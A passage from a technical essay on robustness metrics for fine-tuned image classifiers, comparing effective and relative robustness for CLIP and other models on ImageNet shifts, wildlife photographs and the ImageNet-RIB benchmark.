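The trend for ImageNet classifiers predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.3% on ImageNet. The model trained without similar images reached 44.8%, so its ρ is about +31 points. Against the same trend, the model trained on all the images has a ρ of about +36. Close matches to the test images account for only about 5 of those 36 points, which is good evidence that CLIP didn't simply memorise the test set.

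However, this procedure leaves most drawings in the training data. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and several of them measured the problem a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions. After images similar to any of the six test sets were removed, the share was still at least 6.4%. About three quarters of the renditions that the classifiers could confidently identify remained in the data.

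The 2024 study then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. These are mean accuracies in per cent:

| Training images | Five natural test sets | Seven rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

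Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The true effect may be slightly larger, because up to about 2% of the "natural" images could be misclassified. Some test sets also contained images of the wrong kind. With those removed, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, and the model trained on the random sample scored 39.6%. The ratio between the two kinds of model was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, but it may not hold for billions.

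*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports measurements that are compatible with the 2023 paper's, though it presents its result as a direct challenge to that paper. CLIP's accuracy on sketches comes largely from having seen many other drawings and only slightly from near-copies of the test images. The 2023 paper's suggestion that this high accuracy comes from more general features therefore no longer follows. This argument applies only to renditions, since leaving them out of the training data hardly changed CLIP's ρ on natural images.

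Comparing two fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model is still fair, because both started from a model pretrained on the same drawings. But if WiSE-FT leads on ImageNet-R mainly because it preserves more of what the model learned about drawings, its lead doesn't show how well either method would work on a kind of image missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning. One could test this by using each method to fine-tune the CLIP models trained only on natural images, then comparing the results on renditions.

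### When ρ and usefulness disagree

A model's ρ also does not show whether the model is worth using. In Singh and colleagues' example of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, zero-shot CLIP has a ρ of +8.5, but the alternative to it depends on how many labelled photographs are available. The reference model is MSN, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the labelled photographs. Accuracies are averages over species, in per cent.

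| Labelled photographs | OOD accuracy of MSN | OOD accuracy of zero-shot CLIP | τ of zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 14.2 | 16.8 | +2.6 |
| 12,973 | 21.3 | 16.8 | −4.5 |
| 25,931 | 23.5 | 16.8 | −6.6 |
| 129,809 | 40.0 | 16.8 | −23.2 |

CLIP's ρ is the same in every row because neither the model nor the trend line changes. CLIP is slightly better than the reference model when there are 1,370 labelled photographs, but choosing it when the full training set is available would give up more than half of the available accuracy.

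The disagreement is common among fine-tuning methods too. In their experiments with full training sets, Singh and colleagues report 22 results for robustness methods and zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, the wildlife photographs and Camelyon17. Both ρ and τ are positive in only 10 of them. On the wildlife photographs, both are positive in only one of seven results, which is for WiSE-FT with CLIP. In five of the 22, ρ is positive but τ is negative. For example, applying model soups to MSN on ImageNet gave a ρ of +0.5 and a τ of −10.6.

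A method can also raise OOD accuracy and still have a negative ρ. With 25,931 labelled wildlife photographs, applying LP-FT to MSN raised OOD accuracy by 6.2 points compared with training only a classifier on top of the frozen network. Its ρ was −1.0 because the rise in ID accuracy predicted a slightly larger OOD gain. Someone who needs to identify animals at a new site should still prefer LP-FT to the frozen network.

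Taori and colleagues anticipated much of this objection when they asked for positive ρ and positive τ together. A method with a high ρ and a negative τ can also be interesting to researchers, because it has changed something that ordinary training leaves alone. But even the two scores together don't settle which method to use, because users usually face a mixture of familiar and shifted data. If a share q of the data is shifted, the expected accuracy is

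(1 − q) · acc_ID + q · acc_OOD.

Two ways of fine-tuning CLIP on the full set of wildlife photographs show how much q can matter. Model soups reached 42.4% on familiar cameras and 35.1% on new ones, while LP-FT reached 49.9% and 33.9%. Model soups have a ρ 6.8 points higher, but by this formula LP-FT is more accurate overall unless more than about 86% of the photographs come from new cameras. The 1.2-point OOD lead of model soups is also uncertain, since the OOD accuracy of LP-FT had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across two runs.

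### Fine-tuning on data other than ImageNet

Calculating ρ requires an ID test set and baseline models whose accuracy on that set is comparable to that of the model being scored. The ID test set is fairly easy to choose when models are fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-RIB (Hwang et al., 2024) has no single ID test set because its fine-tuning data vary.

The benchmark consists of eight datasets. Five are the usual ImageNet shifts. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are ImageNet validation images that software has turned into cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C consists of validation images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Each serves once for fine-tuning, with the other seven as test sets. If A_pre(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and Aᵢ(j) is its accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset i, the robustness improvement is

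RIᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} [Aᵢ(j) − A_pre(j)],

where n is 8. This is the average relative robustness, with the pretrained model as the reference. The final score, mRI, is the mean of RIᵢ over the eight fine-tuning sets, and it allows comparisons between methods and between pretraining datasets.

The table shows mRI for three versions of ViT-B/16. All had already been trained on ImageNet, two of them after pretraining on larger datasets. The first row gives their mean accuracy (%) on the eight datasets before the benchmark's fine-tuning.

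| | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first | LAION-2B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy before fine-tuning | 42.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| mRI, standard fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| mRI, linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| mRI, LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| mRI, WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| mRI, average of four models' weights | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

The last row is for a model whose weights are the average of those of the pretrained model, the standard fine-tuned model and two models fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting, EWC and LwF. EWC discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF discourages changes to the model's outputs. Adding these two models to the average helped only slightly, beating WiSE-FT by 0.3 points for the model trained only on ImageNet.

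After standard fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model has a mean accuracy of 23.4%, far below the 44.0% of the model trained only on ImageNet. Much more pretraining data therefore led to a less robust model. Hwang and colleagues limit this finding to contrastively pretrained models such as CLIP, including versions later trained on ImageNet, and to small fine-tuning sets. The supervised models they tested did not collapse in this way.

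The result also depends on how one fine-tunes. With linear probing, the LAION-2B model keeps a mean accuracy of 59.5%, the highest of the three. Even when all the weights are trained, a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate reduce its drop in accuracy to 4.8 points, leaving it at 56.7%. The ImageNet-supervised models stayed within 3 points of their starting accuracy under those settings, so the one trained only on ImageNet would end at no more than about 46%. In that comparison, the LAION-2B model has the lower mRI but is much more accurate.

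Relative robustness has a weakness as a way to compare pretrained models, because a model that starts with high OOD accuracy can lose more. Hwang and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the collapse under their original settings. The ImageNet-21k model started at 57.8%, not far below the LAION-2B model, and lost only 5.5 points.

They also tried to score the benchmark with effective robustness. They treated accuracy on a held-out fifth of each fine-tuning set as ID accuracy, used it to predict OOD accuracy on each of the other datasets, and subtracted that prediction from the actual accuracy. Every mean was negative, for all nine methods and all three models. The table compares the two scores for the model trained only on ImageNet, using the same validation split.

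| Method | Mean relative robustness | Mean effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | +2.8 | −17.6 |
| Linear probing | +1.6 | −11.4 |
| Visual prompt | −4.1 | −13.6 |
| LoRA | +2.6 | −3.7 |
| WiSE-FT | +4.5 | −11.6 |
| Average of four models' weights | +4.8 | −12.7 |

Hwang and colleagues attribute the negative values to mismatched classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 classes, for example, so fine-tuning on it leaves out most of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-Sketch. The values are probably also negative because the predicted scores are too high. A model fine-tuned on sketches scores far higher on sketches than a typical ImageNet classifier would. If the trend comes from models that never trained on sketches, it predicts scores for the other datasets as though this high score reflected general skill.

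The two scores also rank the methods differently. LoRA has by far the highest effective robustness but lower relative robustness than WiSE-FT. The visual prompt, a learned pattern added to every input image, has higher effective robustness than standard fine-tuning, even though it lowers accuracy on the other datasets by 4.1 points and standard fine-tuning raises it by 2.8. Hwang and colleagues found that models tuned with LoRA or the visual prompt hardly learn the fine-tuning data. The ID accuracy of these models therefore stays low, and so does the OOD accuracy predicted from it, which effective robustness uses as its baseline.

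ImageNet-RIB is an unusually hard case for effective robustness. For a single application, one could train ordinary models on the target data, match the classes and fit a proper trend. ImageNet-RIB would need 56 such trends, one for each ordered pair of datasets, and enough fine-tuned models to support each trend.

### What an average can hide

Most papers on robust fine-tuning report a mean over several OOD sets, and a mean can stay level while accuracy on the individual sets changes a lot. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-21k model on the ImageNet validation images and found these changes in accuracy:

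| Test set | Change in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −3.8 |
| ObjectNet | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | +9.4 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-C | +3.2 |

After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points on five of the eight sets. The mean change across all eight is +0.2 points only because accuracy rose on the other three, which consist of altered versions of the validation images that the model had just trained on.

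The usual five-set average avoids this problem, but its test sets are not independent. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, and removing the LAION images most similar to one of them also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the other. These two sets make up two fifths of the average, so a method that mainly preserves knowledge of drawings can look robust in general.

A mean is still a reasonable summary for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect, and it is less noisy than the result on any one test set. Listing the result for each test set alongside the mean solves most of the problem. Doing this for ρ requires a separate trend for every test set, including ImageNet-A, where the trend is steep and the score is fragile.

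### Which measure fits which question?

The alternatives to single-ID ρ answer different questions, so they can disagree about a method without any of them being wrong.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ID ρ | Is the model more accurate under shift than is typical for its ID accuracy? | An agreed ID test set and baseline models that follow a clear trend |
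| OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy | Which of two methods does better under shift when both are equally good on ordinary data? | Enough versions of each method for their ID accuracies to overlap |
| Full α curve | Which combinations of ID and OOD accuracy can one get by averaging weights? | Two sets of weights that can be averaged, and tests at many values of α |
| Relative robustness τ | Is the method more accurate on this shifted data than the alternative? | A suitable reference model |
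| Multi-ID ρ | Is the model more accurate under shift than its accuracy on both pretraining and fine-tuning data predicts? | Test images from both sources and many baseline models |

Comparing OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy is usually the most direct way to choose between two fine-tuning methods for the same pretrained model, because it doesn't require an agreed baseline. This comparison doesn't work if one method never reaches the other's ID accuracy, and matching the models by hand leaves some room to choose a favourable pair.

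A full α curve reduces that freedom because it shows the whole range of trade-offs. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is more accurate under shift at every ID accuracy they share. The best point on the curve still depends on the expected data. For the largest CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues tested, lowering α from 0.50 to 0.40 gains 0.4 points under shift but loses 0.6 on ImageNet, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 60% of the images are shifted.

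A curve also needs two useful endpoints. MSN has no zero-shot classifier, so Singh and colleagues averaged the weights of a linear-probed model and an LP-FT model. On the wildlife photographs with the full training set, the averaged model at α = 0.5 had a ρ of −3.8 and a τ of −5.9.

Relative robustness needs the least data, but its meaning changes with the reference model. In ImageNet-RIB, WiSE-FT has an mRI of −21.6 for the LAION-2B model relative to the model before fine-tuning, but it is 16.5 points ahead of standard fine-tuning. The first number is relevant to someone who could leave the model unchanged, and the second to someone who has to fine-tune all the weights.

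Multi-ID ρ helps explain where a gain comes from, but it can't show how a model handles a style it has never seen. Measuring that requires controlling the pretraining data, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* did. Each of its larger CLIP models took several days to train on a machine with four or eight high-end GPUs, so few researchers can repeat this training for every fine-tuning method they want to test.
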